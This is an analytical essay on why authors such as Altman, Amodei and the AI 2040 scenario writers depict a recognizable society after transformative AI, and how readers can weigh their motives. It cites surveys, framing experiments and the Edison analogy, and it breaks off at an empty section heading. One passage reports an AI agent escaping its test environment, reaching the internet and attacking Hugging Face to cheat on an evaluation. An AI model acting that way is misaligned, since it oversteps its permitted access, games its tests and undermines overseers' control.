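# Why writers depict a recognizable society after transformative AI, and how far to believe them

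## What a recognizable society means in accounts of life after transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A depiction of it is any text, scenario, story or advertisement that shows life afterwards. Many depictions combine enormous technical change with a recognizable society, one whose politics, work, family life and pastimes would be familiar to readers today. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress within five to ten years, in a world that still has democracies, motor-vehicle offices and video games. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Amodei runs Anthropic and Altman runs OpenAI, companies that build such systems.

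The pairing is puzzling because science and social life have tended to change together. The last hundred years of research came with votes for women in most countries, the contraceptive pill and the two-day weekend. An author who fits the next hundred years of research into a decade but leaves parliaments, careers and weekends unchanged may have concluded that they will last, or may have kept them for some other reason. A reader can rarely tell which from the text alone.

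### How large a change the term implies

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. His short definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because applying this definition takes a lot of judgment, he added a longer one with concrete conditions, any one of which is enough. AI systems qualify if they could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing the technology that drives such a transition. They also qualify if they could perform the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons qualify if they become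 the main driver of a change that large.

Karnofsky's condition about jobs concerns what AI can do, and it refers to the jobs of 2016. A story can therefore have AI do all of that work while most adults still have careers, without contradiction, though its author should explain what the new careers are. More generally, Karnofsky specified how large the transition is but not which parts of life it changes.

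Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it as describing a smaller change, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much more modest. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. A reader who expects a change that large will want a reason for each familiar feature of an imagined future, such as ordinary elections and office jobs, that would not seem odd to a reader expecting a modest change.

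### The parts of a recognizable society

"Is this society recognizable?" is too coarse a question to answer in one go. It breaks into five that a reader can check against the text:

- Form of government: do states still exist, and do citizens still choose who runs them?
- Work and income: what share of adults do paid work, and do they live on their wages?
- Family: who lives together, who raises children, and how long do people live?
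- Pastimes: what do people do when nobody is paying them?
- Decisions: who has the last word on law, budgets and weapons, humans or AI systems?

The question about decisions needs its own line because a country could keep its president and its parliament after both had stopped deciding much.

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, some parts of society remain much more recognizable than others. The United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Work and income become unrecognizable. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a citizens' dividend, which according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) rises from $25,000 per person per year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Government looks more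 familiar, since an American president and a Chinese leader still run day-to-day policy even after 2040. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, said in an interview that he expects today's political factions to have been "totally destroyed and rebuilt" by 2037 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Humans still make policy, while AI systems that everyone has good reason to trust have the final say over a few matters such as nuclear weapons, and can refuse an order to launch.

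A held-fixed assumption is anything an author carries over from the present. Authors may or may not argue for these assumptions, but when they do, readers can dispute the reasoning. Kokotajlo, for example, expects society to change more slowly than technology because social change depends on people, who will still think at their old speed even if AIs think a hundred times faster. He adds that people who consult such AIs all day will change faster than people ever have, so he puts the true pace somewhere in between.

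*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* criticizes economists who write about the world after AGI for varying the parameters of their models while assuming, without saying so, that the underlying structure stays the same. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

Some of the assumptions that these depictions hold fixed can at least be compared with a model. Restrepo (2025) models growth and wages if computing power can do all economically valuable work. As computing expands, labour's share of national income falls toward zero. Wages need not, because they settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. Humans may also keep some work that growth does not depend on. This result is compatible with depictions full of people with jobs but, if the model holds, rules out those in which most national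 income still reaches households as wages.

Authors don't have to keep the family fixed either. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Humans' scarcity mindset inhibits our willingness to embrace abundance* hopes that by 2040 people will have stopped prizing large numbers of children, and that a "family" of 12 or 20 will include great-grandparents and third cousins. The contributor also imagines competition becoming one lifestyle among many. Although this is a hope rather than a forecast, it suggests that writers who keep the familiar household are choosing to do so.

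### Four kinds of text

How much a reader can learn from a depiction of a familiar society depends on its author's purpose. Forecasters say what they expect, and events can prove them wrong. A recommendation describes what people ought to bring about, and critics can object that it is undesirable or unachievable. Novelists commit only to a coherent world, not to a forecast or recommendation, though Amodei counts science fiction among the few sources of expansive thought experiments about the future. Promoters try to get an audience to buy, invest in or support something. Their material may contain accurate forecasts, but they would not judge its success by its accuracy.

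AI Futures Project introduces *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and as plausible enough to aim for. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, the authors give a 5–20% probability that something like the plan happens, and Kokotajlo's overall view is that humanity will not solve the problems in time. So a reader who cites the comfortable citizens of *AI 2040* as what these forecasters expect has misread them.

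A recommendation still contains conditional predictions. Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing to the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten that America acts wisely in it by "narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably. The figure of 8% in work is a claim about what would happen if governments adopted the plan, and critics can hold the authors to that claim.

The same team's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, is a forecast. Its summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as the authors' best guess. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they deny mixing prediction with recommendation and say they hope the events do not happen. A contributor to Reboot's *The future is constructed, not predicted* objected that readers could easily miss this statement of hope because it was in a footnote inside an information box. Some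 labels also clarify how to read a scenario less than they seem to. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) opens with a notice that it is not a statement of policy, but it could still be read in several other ways.

Many texts are of more than one kind. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treats Altman's essay as a serious piece meant to both inform and persuade. Amodei called the predictions in *Machines of Loving Grace* earnest and sincere, and later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, described that essay as laying out "the dream of a civilization". It makes sense to classify mixed texts claim by claim, since a sentence about cancer mortality can be a forecast even when the same essay's paragraphs about democracy are mostly hope.

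### How a familiar picture arises

The simplest explanation for a recognizable society is that the author expects one, which makes the depiction a sincere prediction. But a person can hold an expectation without ever having examined it, as Cunningham (2026) admits in *Taking AGI Literally*. After two years of work on the economics of AI, he felt he had never really asked what the world would be like if computers could literally do everything humans can do. When he did, he concluded that things "would go bananas". Nothing in his account suggests that he had been trying to soothe anyone. He had pictured a world like the present because he had not looked for what would change it. Such a depiction is sincere but of little use to a reader, because its author had not weighed the alternatives.

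An author can also have a strategic motive, which is a reason to depict something because of its effect on an audience. For example, an author might want to calm the public, or to keep the attention of officials who would stop reading at the mention of uploaded minds. An author with a strategic motive may still believe what they write, since people often have good strategic reasons for saying what they think.

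Craft constraints, meaning limits on what an author can write or a reader can follow, also shape a depiction without any intent to persuade. A forecast in story form has to be specific even where its authors are unsure. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the guest recalls that the team made itself pick one set of goals for the AIs in the story, although it gave that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Academic journals impose other limits. An economist commenting on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* reports that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and editors play safe, so small modifications of the established literature are much easier to publish. If that is right, the published literature would look more familiar than economists' beliefs even if every economist wrote exactly what they thought, because the stranger papers would go unpublished.

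These origins sometimes combine in a single decision. *AI 2040* includes shorter sketches of alternative plans, among them Plan S, which aims at a much longer delay. A reader asked why Plan S made no use of human intelligence enhancement, such as genetic selection of children or brain implants. One of the authors replied in the comments under the AI Futures Project announcement. The alternative plans had received less detail than the main one, and the author did not think enhancement as important as others do. The topic would also "raise a lot of hackles", so the author would bring it up only if it really mattered. The format, the author's beliefs and the likely reaction of the audience all favored leaving enhancement out, which made the children in the imagined future more ordinary. The expected reaction seems to have raised the standard for including the topic, and the author did not think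 it important enough to meet that standard. A change in either judgment might have put enhancement into the plan.

The example also shows why leaving something out differs from stating a falsehood. Nobody wrote that enhancement would not happen, but readers fill gaps with what they know of the present. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that the "cure cancer, solve energy" outlook, which it attributes to most leaders of frontier AI companies, leaves open who will hold power once those problems are solved. A reader will probably assume that today's governments will, though no author has said so. An author can also acknowledge and explain an omission, as Amodei does when he says that he left out mind uploading because it probably falls outside his five-to-ten-year window.

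How misleading an omission is depends on how much including the missing detail would change the rest of the picture. A scene of a family voting together would stay the same if the writer added a new theory of particle physics, but the election would be very different if a few billion digital minds could also vote.

### Evidence of motive

The best evidence that an author wrote for effect is usually the author's own explanation, particularly when it is specific and mildly embarrassing. The remark about raised hackles is a good example because it concerns one topic, answered a direct question, and was something a person who wanted to look like a neutral forecaster would have had reason not to say. But people do not always know why they wrote something, and an author can give a respectable reason instead of the real one.

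It also helps to compare what an author tells different audiences. If someone describes elected governments to officials and auctions of galaxies to fellow specialists, they probably tailored the first account to the officials. Astral Codex Ten reports such a division between the main text of *AI 2040* and its epilogue. The comparison works only if both audiences heard about the same subject and the same period. Accounts can also differ because a short article has less room than a long appendix, or because the author changed their mind between the two.

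A third test is to compare authors who have the suspected motive with authors who lack it, which can weaken the suspicion as well as strengthen it. If executives with a product to sell and forecasters with none both depict elections surviving, the wish to sell is not needed to explain the elections. If only the executives depict full employment, the suspicion about jobs gets stronger, although the two groups may also be assuming different technology. Authors with no motive at all are hard to find. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a nonprofit, which has no model to sell but does ask for donations. Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns, and a commenter offered this as a sign of independence. The critic replied in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* that leaving shows a serious disagreement with the company but does not show that a person has dropped its working assumptions.

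Tone is much weaker evidence than any of these. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future, but allows that he may believe them. This concession is right, and it undoes most of the criticism, because enthusiasts and salesmen sound alike. An author who stands to gain from a claim has a motive for making it, but that motive may not have influenced the writing.

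A proven motive weakens a company's word as evidence, but it does not show that a depiction is false. A company may profit when the public believes that family life will survive transformative AI, and family life may still survive. If its executives would have written the same sentence whatever they believed, the sentence gives readers almost no reason to change their minds in either direction, so it would also be a mistake to conclude from it that the family is doomed. Readers have to go back to evidence that does not depend on the executives' sincerity. For work and income, that means arguments like Restrepo's, whose result about wages is only as sound as its assumptions, whoever finds it convenient.

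## Reassuring the public

An author can calm people about transformative AI without writing anything false. The author works out what readers fear losing, usually their work, their say over events or their sense of being needed, and then picks things that will probably survive and that address those fears. Readers worried about their jobs read that people will find new things to do, and readers who fear that machines will replace them read that people will go on caring about each other. The author dwells on these continuities. Any changes the author mentions take up little room or come just before something comforting.

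An author who simply expects those things to survive could write the same passage, so the pattern alone does not prove that the author wants to reassure readers.

### What people fear

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned and only 9% more excited, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which has a margin of error of 1.8 points, shows that concern jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed within two points of that level since. Among adults under 30, however, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in June 2026.

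Pew also found that 71% of respondents expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expect more. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their own job to generative AI within two years.

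Loss of control worries people at least as much. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. When asked about AI's pace, 64% chose "too fast" over "about right" and "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same share, 63%, in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. That wording is easy to agree with, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely.

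These answers also came from people a pollster had just asked about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) drew on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries and reported that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about AI, 60% worried about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In focus groups, people often talked about respect and about how replaceable they were, so a wage alone would not address their fear about work.

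### A close reading of "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman published his essay in June 2025, the same month Pew found half of Americans more concerned than excited about AI. He opens by saying that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building superintelligence. Later he writes that in the most important ways the 2030s "may not be wildly different", since people will still love their families and swim in lakes. But in the next paragraph he predicts that in other very important ways the decade is "likely going to be wildly different from any time that has come before".

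The two statements are compatible because each covers only some aspects of life. But Altman writes that continuity "may" hold and that upheaval is "likely", so a reader who mainly remembers the lakes has remembered the claim he is less sure of.

On work, he concedes that there will be "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away". In the same sentence he says the world will get so rich so quickly that people can seriously consider new policies, but he names none. People found new things to do and to want after the industrial revolution, and he expects them to do so again. He adds that humans have a lasting advantage over AI because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. That addresses the fear of being unneeded more directly than money would.

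Further on he admits that all this is hard to imagine, but says that living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable". He doesn't specify who will find it manageable, and a software executive might while a dispatcher whose whole occupation has vanished might not.

So far the essay fits the pattern of alarming news followed immediately by comfort, but elsewhere it reverses the order. The lakes come before the upheaval, and when Altman discusses brain-computer interfaces, he says that many people will live much as they do now before saying that some will "plug in". He also offers little comfort to readers who fear losing control of AI. Apart from remarking that society is resilient and adapts quickly, he lists work still to be done, first making AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want, and then making superintelligence cheap and spreading it widely.

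The best-known objection to the lake sentence comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he points out that people in 1000 BCE loved their families, played games and swam in lakes, and that people in 100,000 BCE plausibly did too. He concludes that the sentence amounts to little more than a claim that people in the 2030s will be alive. He is right that it excludes little. A country with no elections and no paid work would satisfy it, and so would a world in which AI systems made every important decision.

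Altman's prediction does exclude human extinction, one of the worries people reported to Quinnipiac. Here he drops the hedge and writes that people "will" still do these things. But he gives no argument for this, and it seems to depend on solving the problems he himself lists as unsolved.

Altman could answer that he was saying what matters most in life, and that family and play matter more than the form of government or the job market. Many people would agree, though they might still want to know how they will support themselves.

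Zvi and Altman disagree less about work than the tone of their essays suggests. Zvi argues that earlier technologies were tools that let people do more, whereas an AI better than humans at everything will also take whatever new jobs appear. He makes an exception for activities that don't count unless a human does them, such as chess, where computers play far better but people still want to see two humans play. Altman's remark about caring for other people is in effect a bet that there will be many such activities. Zvi expects few, and neither writer estimates how many people these activities could employ.

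### Was the essay meant to calm people?

Faster, Please! reads Altman's essay as a strategically timed answer to public anxiety and to Amodei's warnings of 20% unemployment. It guesses that Altman knew of Pew research in which only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. Zvi finds it hard not to read the essay as a request to be left unregulated. Both readings are plausible, but both writers infer Altman's motive from the essay's timing and content, without quoting him on his purpose.

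Altman's record also suggests that he has not had a consistent policy of reassuring people. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* recalls that in 2015 he said, perhaps as a joke, that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", and that in 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Also in 2023, he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He may have changed his mind by 2025, or changed his approach once the public was worried. Because these remarks come from different years, they can't show which.

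A year after the essay, Altman was as cheerful as before. In a podcast interview released in July 2026, he said "We are now, like, in the singularity" and that he expected the result to be "hugely positive". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) discusses the interview alongside an incident from the week before, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst, told the reporter that this did not amount to a singularity, because the models were pursuing a task set by humans and OpenAI could still shut them down.

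In Altman's version, as Quiroz-Gutierrez explains, the transformation begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. If so, a normal day is no evidence that the singularity hasn't started, and poor evidence that the rest will be gentle. Zvi had made a similar point about the opening of Altman's essay, where Altman finds the approach of superintelligence less weird than it should be. Zvi argued that the world wouldn't look strange until superintelligence was actually built.

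### Experiments on how people respond

If a reassuring depiction works, it should change what people fear or what they want governments to do. The most relevant experiments mainly tested frightening descriptions.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five headlines with short lead texts about either AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correction for testing multiple hypotheses. These headlines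 did not consistently lower concern about present harms.

Five alarming news items in a row moved beliefs by about a quarter of a point. One upbeat essay, read among everything else people hear about AI, probably does less. The headlines about benefits are the closest to a reassuring depiction, but they described useful things AI can do without saying that ordinary life would go on.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied the date instead. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes how they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to a text forecasting job losses from transformative AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the three texts raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing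 Jobs to AI* (2025) calls the rise in concern modest and reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The researchers suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible. They did the survey in March 2024, and people who have since watched AI agents do office work might find the early dates easier to believe.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI risk, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, messages about children also scored highly, and messages about human extinction did worst. The study ranked the messages but had no control group, so it doesn't show whether any of them changed readers' fear or political views. The researchers also want to mobilise the public, though that gives them a strong reason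 to find out which messages work.

The researchers explain the ranking by arguing that people engage more with things they can connect to their own lives, and that nobody has experienced a machine takeover. A parent can easily picture a lonely child and a chatbot. An author who wants to frighten readers therefore has good reason to write about households and offices too. Reassurance comes from the household being fine at the end of the story, so a recognizable setting alone is weak evidence that the author meant to calm anyone.

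None of these experiments compares a familiar future with an unfamiliar one. A direct test would hold the technology and dates constant and change only whether people still have jobs, elections and households like today's. It would also need to vary how pleasant the society is separately from how familiar it is. A future can be unfamiliar but comfortable, as in *AI 2040*, where hardly anyone works and everyone is rich, or familiar but bad, as with mass unemployment under an ordinary parliament. Testing all four combinations would show whether people are calmer because they recognize the society or because they would like to live in it. Until someone runs such a study, the claim that familiarity itself reassures people about AI rests on analogy.

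### Edison's electric light

The usual analogy is Thomas Edison's introduction of electric lighting. When he began, large American cities had used gas for over 50 years, and he expected resistance from consumers, politicians and the gas companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Edison and the Electric Light (A)*. He responded by making the new system look like the old one. Rutgers' *Conceiving the System* describes his 1878 plan to send current through underground mains like gas mains, run the wires through existing gas pipes inside buildings, put the lamps in converted gas fixtures and charge by a similar meter.

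*When innovations meet institutions* (Hargadon and Douglas, 2001) argues that much of this was deliberate and costly. Edison incorporated as a gas company and paid enormous sums for the meters. *How innovators negotiate entrenched mental models* (Silberzahn, 2023) recounts that he also limited his bulbs to about the brightness of a gas flame, roughly that of a 12-watt bulb, although electricity could do much better. Within fourteen years his system had replaced the gas infrastructure.

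Hargadon and Douglas use the term "robust design" for a design whose details fit a new product into the familiar world while leaving it free to develop later. They contrast Edison's electric light with his phonograph and with Prodigy, an early online service, which in their account failed because people could not work out what to do with them. Hargadon (2013), in *Designing the Revolution*, concludes more generally that an innovation's fate depends less on technical superiority than on the details of its design. A few cases can illustrate that but can't establish it, since plenty of familiar-looking products must have failed too. The electric light also resembled gas lighting partly for engineering reasons. Edison's early lamps needed circuits in which each lamp could switch on and off separately, and this happened to suit customers used to gas.

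The resemblance also worried some people. IEEE-USA InSight describes a "tidal-wave of anxiety" among investors in gas companies when Edison announced his plans. A lamp that fits into a gas fixture is easy for a householder to accept, which also makes it an obvious threat to anyone who sells gas. Similarly, an AI system that fits into an existing office may be easy for the employer to adopt and alarming to the people who work there.

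Edison's lamp differs from Altman's essay in a more basic way. Edison built the familiarity into the product, so customers who expected something like gaslight got it, whereas a writer who describes a familiar future does nothing to make the future familiar. The dim bulb also won customers' acceptance of electric light, which they could judge for themselves, but they learned very little from it about what electricity would later do to factories and homes.

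### Panic, preparation and trust

The obvious defence of reassuring depictions is that frightened people make bad decisions. Some fears about AI may well be exaggerated, and an author who thinks so does nothing wrong by correcting them. A terrifying scenario could also leave readers less prepared than a calm one. Trippenbach and colleagues cite psychological research in which people reminded of death became defensive and rejected the message.

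Zvi criticizes Altman but also offers a second defence of him. The commentator Matt Yglesias had wished that Altman would say which new policies he had in mind. Zvi replies that many of them would involve painful trade-offs, and that anyone who names such a trade-off before it becomes unavoidable invites attack and gains nothing. He considers this a strong argument for keeping quiet. A reader commenting under his post objected that Altman seemed to be pretending the trade-offs did not exist.

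There is little sign of a panic to prevent, though. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slows them down. These demands are measured, but a company that wants to move fast may find them inconvenient, so Zvi's suspicion about regulation deserves to be taken seriously. Still, an essay might not weaken them. Menon and Zhang raised people's worry without changing the policies they supported, and lowering it might have just as little effect.

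Critics also argue that calm readers won't prepare. Workers can't prepare for whole classes of jobs going away without some idea of which classes and roughly when, and Altman provides neither. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. Someone who feels that responsibility but takes "we will figure out new things to do" as a promise has a reason to wait. None of the experiments measured whether people do wait, so the size of this harm is unknown.

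The risk to trust is easier to see, because AI executives have little of it left. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have not much trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies. If the 2030s turn out to be unmanageable for a large minority, those people will remember who told them otherwise, and may then disbelieve a true statement from the same companies, such as that an escaped system is back under control. Altman did warn about jobs, but only in half a sentence. *AI 2040* gives the share of people still in work and the income that replaces wages, with a year for each. These numbers may frighten readers more than his essay does, but readers can plan around them or dispute them.

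## Being taken seriously by officials and experts

Officials and experts can do more about AI than most readers, so an author has a particular reason to keep their attention by leaving out anything that sounds like science fiction. The author may tone the future down so that officials believe a warning, rather than to calm anyone.

An author can also depict a familiar society to argue against regulation. If ordinary courts, agencies and job markets still work after transformative AI, existing law may look adequate, and a company can say that it needs few new rules. But writers who tone down their depictions to be believed don't necessarily oppose regulation, and some of those who did so most openly want much stricter rules.

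### Amodei's reasons for his tone

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of AI. He thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, so he can change more by talking about risks. He also thinks companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists, and he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Finally, he wanted to avoid what he calls "sci-fi" baggage. He then promises to describe a good future while avoiding these pitfalls.

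By baggage he means an excessive focus on things like uploaded minds, space exploration and "general cyberpunk vibes". He thinks this tone makes people take the claims less seriously and makes the whole subject seem unreal, which is a clearer statement of a strategic motive than most authors give. He adds that his complaint is not about whether the technologies are possible or likely.

Amodei also objects that the science-fiction style carries unstated assumptions about which futures are desirable and how social problems will turn out. That is fair, but a familiar setting carries assumptions too. When he imagines AI helping people to get everything the government owes them, his readers will picture today's government with better service. He suggests that AI may be the first technology able to make broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable way, then says he isn't proposing to replace judges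 with it, but doesn't explain why the judges should stay.

Amodei was also writing for specialists. He would like biologists, economists and experts in international relations to write a better version of his essay, which he calls a "starting prompt" for them. This gives him a reason to stick to questions that specialists know how to assess, such as whether clinical trials could run faster, and to avoid those that no profession has much experience with, such as how uploaded minds would vote.

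The essay does include some strange ideas. Amodei thinks AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that the present economic system will no longer make sense, and he suspects that "some new and stranger thing will be needed". His candidates include a capitalist economy of AI systems that give humans resources based on what the AIs think makes sense to reward, and an economy that runs on Whuffie points, a reputation currency from a science-fiction novel. If he had been determined to hide everything odd from policymakers, he would have cut these. He also closes with the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, and admits in a footnote that he is breaking his own rule about science fiction. The Culture is far stranger than anything he predicts for the first decade, because superintelligent machines run it.

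### The "tame" footnote

In another footnote, which is harder to interpret, Amodei expects a minority of readers to find his predictions "pretty tame" and tells them to "touch grass", internet slang for going outside to regain perspective. More importantly, he says, "tame is good from a societal perspective", because he thinks the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb without extreme turbulence.

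He could mean that a tame depiction is better to publish because more people will listen to it, and his remarks about science fiction make this plausible. He could also mean that a tame future is better to live in. The rest of the footnote supports this second reading, since the turbulence he mentions would come from rapid change and not from an essay about it.

An Anthropic employee took it the second way while discussing Amodei's essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The employee also used it to predict that the outcome will probably be tamer than it could have been, because humanity as a whole probably doesn't want things to get incredibly strange very quickly.

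If Amodei was talking about what to publish, he may expect something stranger than he describes, and readers should allow for that. If he was talking about what to live through, the tame picture is partly a preference, and it is a forecast only if somebody can hold the pace down. A second commenter doubted that anybody could, because the technology would be extremely valuable and militarily relevant, so restraining it would take unprecedented international coordination. The commenter added that if Amodei had in mind a world that had managed this, most readers of the essay would never realise it.

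The employee replied that it might happen in several ways. One country could gain enough of a lead to make the others slow down. Methods for keeping AI systems safe might work at the level of a human genius but fail well above it, and safe systems would then decline to build unsafe successors. Zoning rules, slow experiments and compulsory human oversight might also cause delays. But the employee accepted that the essay should have made its conditions clearer. Amodei argues separately that physical and social limits slow down even very intelligent systems, which would keep the decade tamer without anyone deciding to slow down.

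A less charitable commenter guessed that "touch grass" was a signal that Amodei and Anthropic were on the side of "Serious People". The commenter thought that at least a fifth of Anthropic's first 150 or so employees, and maybe half, would find the essay tame, and doubted that Amodei considered wilder futures fundamentally implausible. They gave a 20% chance to the alternative, that he sincerely thinks such futures extremely unlikely. The employee answered that in the footnote Amodei was teasing people who find the essay's contents tame, not people who think wilder things are possible. That reading fits the wording better. Still, a joke at the expense of enthusiasts signals to officials that the writer isn't one of them, whether or not Amodei intended it to.

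### The charge that the essay was "filtered"

The harshest criticism in the thread was a reply to someone who had written that Amodei shared his real thinking much better than Altman had recently done. The critic called the essay "not much less deceptive", then edited the comment to add "or at least, 'filtered'". In the critic's view, Amodei had chosen the beliefs that would best help to build a positive story about AI, rather than those most relevant to an average person trying to understand it.

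The critic's evidence came mostly from Anthropic's other publications. The word "extinction" did not appear on the company's website or Amodei's own, and "existential" and "existentially" appeared only three times across the two sites. Anthropic wrote instead about "catastrophic" risk, which most readers would take to include much smaller disasters, such as one that does $100 million of damage. Amodei had also published a long, deliberately readable account of how AI could help with poverty, health and peace. The critic thought one should expect this from a company that sells AI.

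Other commenters offered several defences:

- Amodei says at the start that he thinks about risks a great deal and that this essay is about what happens if everything goes right. One commenter thought this a perfectly coherent thing to write.
- Writing for a large audience can't carry much nuance, particularly when opponents will exploit any complication. The critic replied that this might explain one essay but not the pattern across everything Anthropic had published.
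- Amodei had spoken about extinction elsewhere. His written testimony to the Senate in July 2023 mentioned existential risk as a serious possibility, and he signed the same one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman did.

The testimony is the strongest evidence against the idea that Amodei filters what he tells officials. He would have most reason to keep alarming or exotic claims from senators, yet he told them something that the critic could hardly find on his company's website. The website's omissions may have had more to do with customers, or with the staff who wrote it.

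The Anthropic employee wrote that the essay was obviously not for people who have already worked out timetables for taking apart the planet Mercury, but that, as far as the employee knew, everything in it honestly reflected what Amodei believes. The employee did not think it dishonest to leave out the wilder possibilities. If AI turns out to be aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want, the employee expects advanced nanotechnology and Dyson spheres, which are structures that capture most of a star's energy. The employee first put the chance of such things within the essay's five-to-ten-year window at 30–40%, then on reflection gave 50–60% for uploaded minds and a civilisation using energy on the scale of a planet or a star within a decade of the first powerful AI.

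Those numbers support the critic's case more than the employee seems to have intended. The employee, an informed and sympathetic reader, thought it about as likely as not that the decade would contain the things Amodei had left out of his essay because they sounded like science fiction. Amodei may give them much lower odds, and the employee guessed that he was somewhat less convinced about Dyson spheres. But the exchange shows that an essay can be sincere in every sentence and still depict a much more ordinary future than a colleague expects. "Filtered" is a better word for this than "deceptive", because Amodei had announced that he was avoiding such subjects.

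Another commenter wanted Amodei to say how fast energy and industrial production would grow if nobody held them back, a question his choice of topics let him avoid. They expected energy production to rise more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI surpassed top human experts in 2027 and whoever was in control went as fast as possible. If Amodei thought people would deliberately slow things down, the commenter said, he should have written that. Zvi, in *AI #86*, noticed the same gap but minded it less. He described the essay as an outline of what powerful AI could do given years of "relative normality". On this account, Amodei assumes normality so that he can discuss medicine and poverty, and the essay gives no evidence that normality will last.

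One contributor to the thread guessed that Amodei wanted a particular group, maybe politicians, to take a radical future more seriously. The contributor also found it hard to separate what Amodei believes at gut level from what he thinks it "expedient to publish". If the guess is right, the essay's familiar features are a concession to readers who expect very little change. A politician who took those features as the full extent of Amodei's expectations would still expect too little change, though more than before reading the essay.

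The critic had mocked the idea that Amodei would soon publish an equally thorough and readable account of the dangers. Fifteen months later Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he wrote to jar people and start a public debate, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Its publication weakens the claim that he was hiding the risks, but it is little evidence of whether he also leaves out strange good outcomes.

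### How AI 2040 changed before publication

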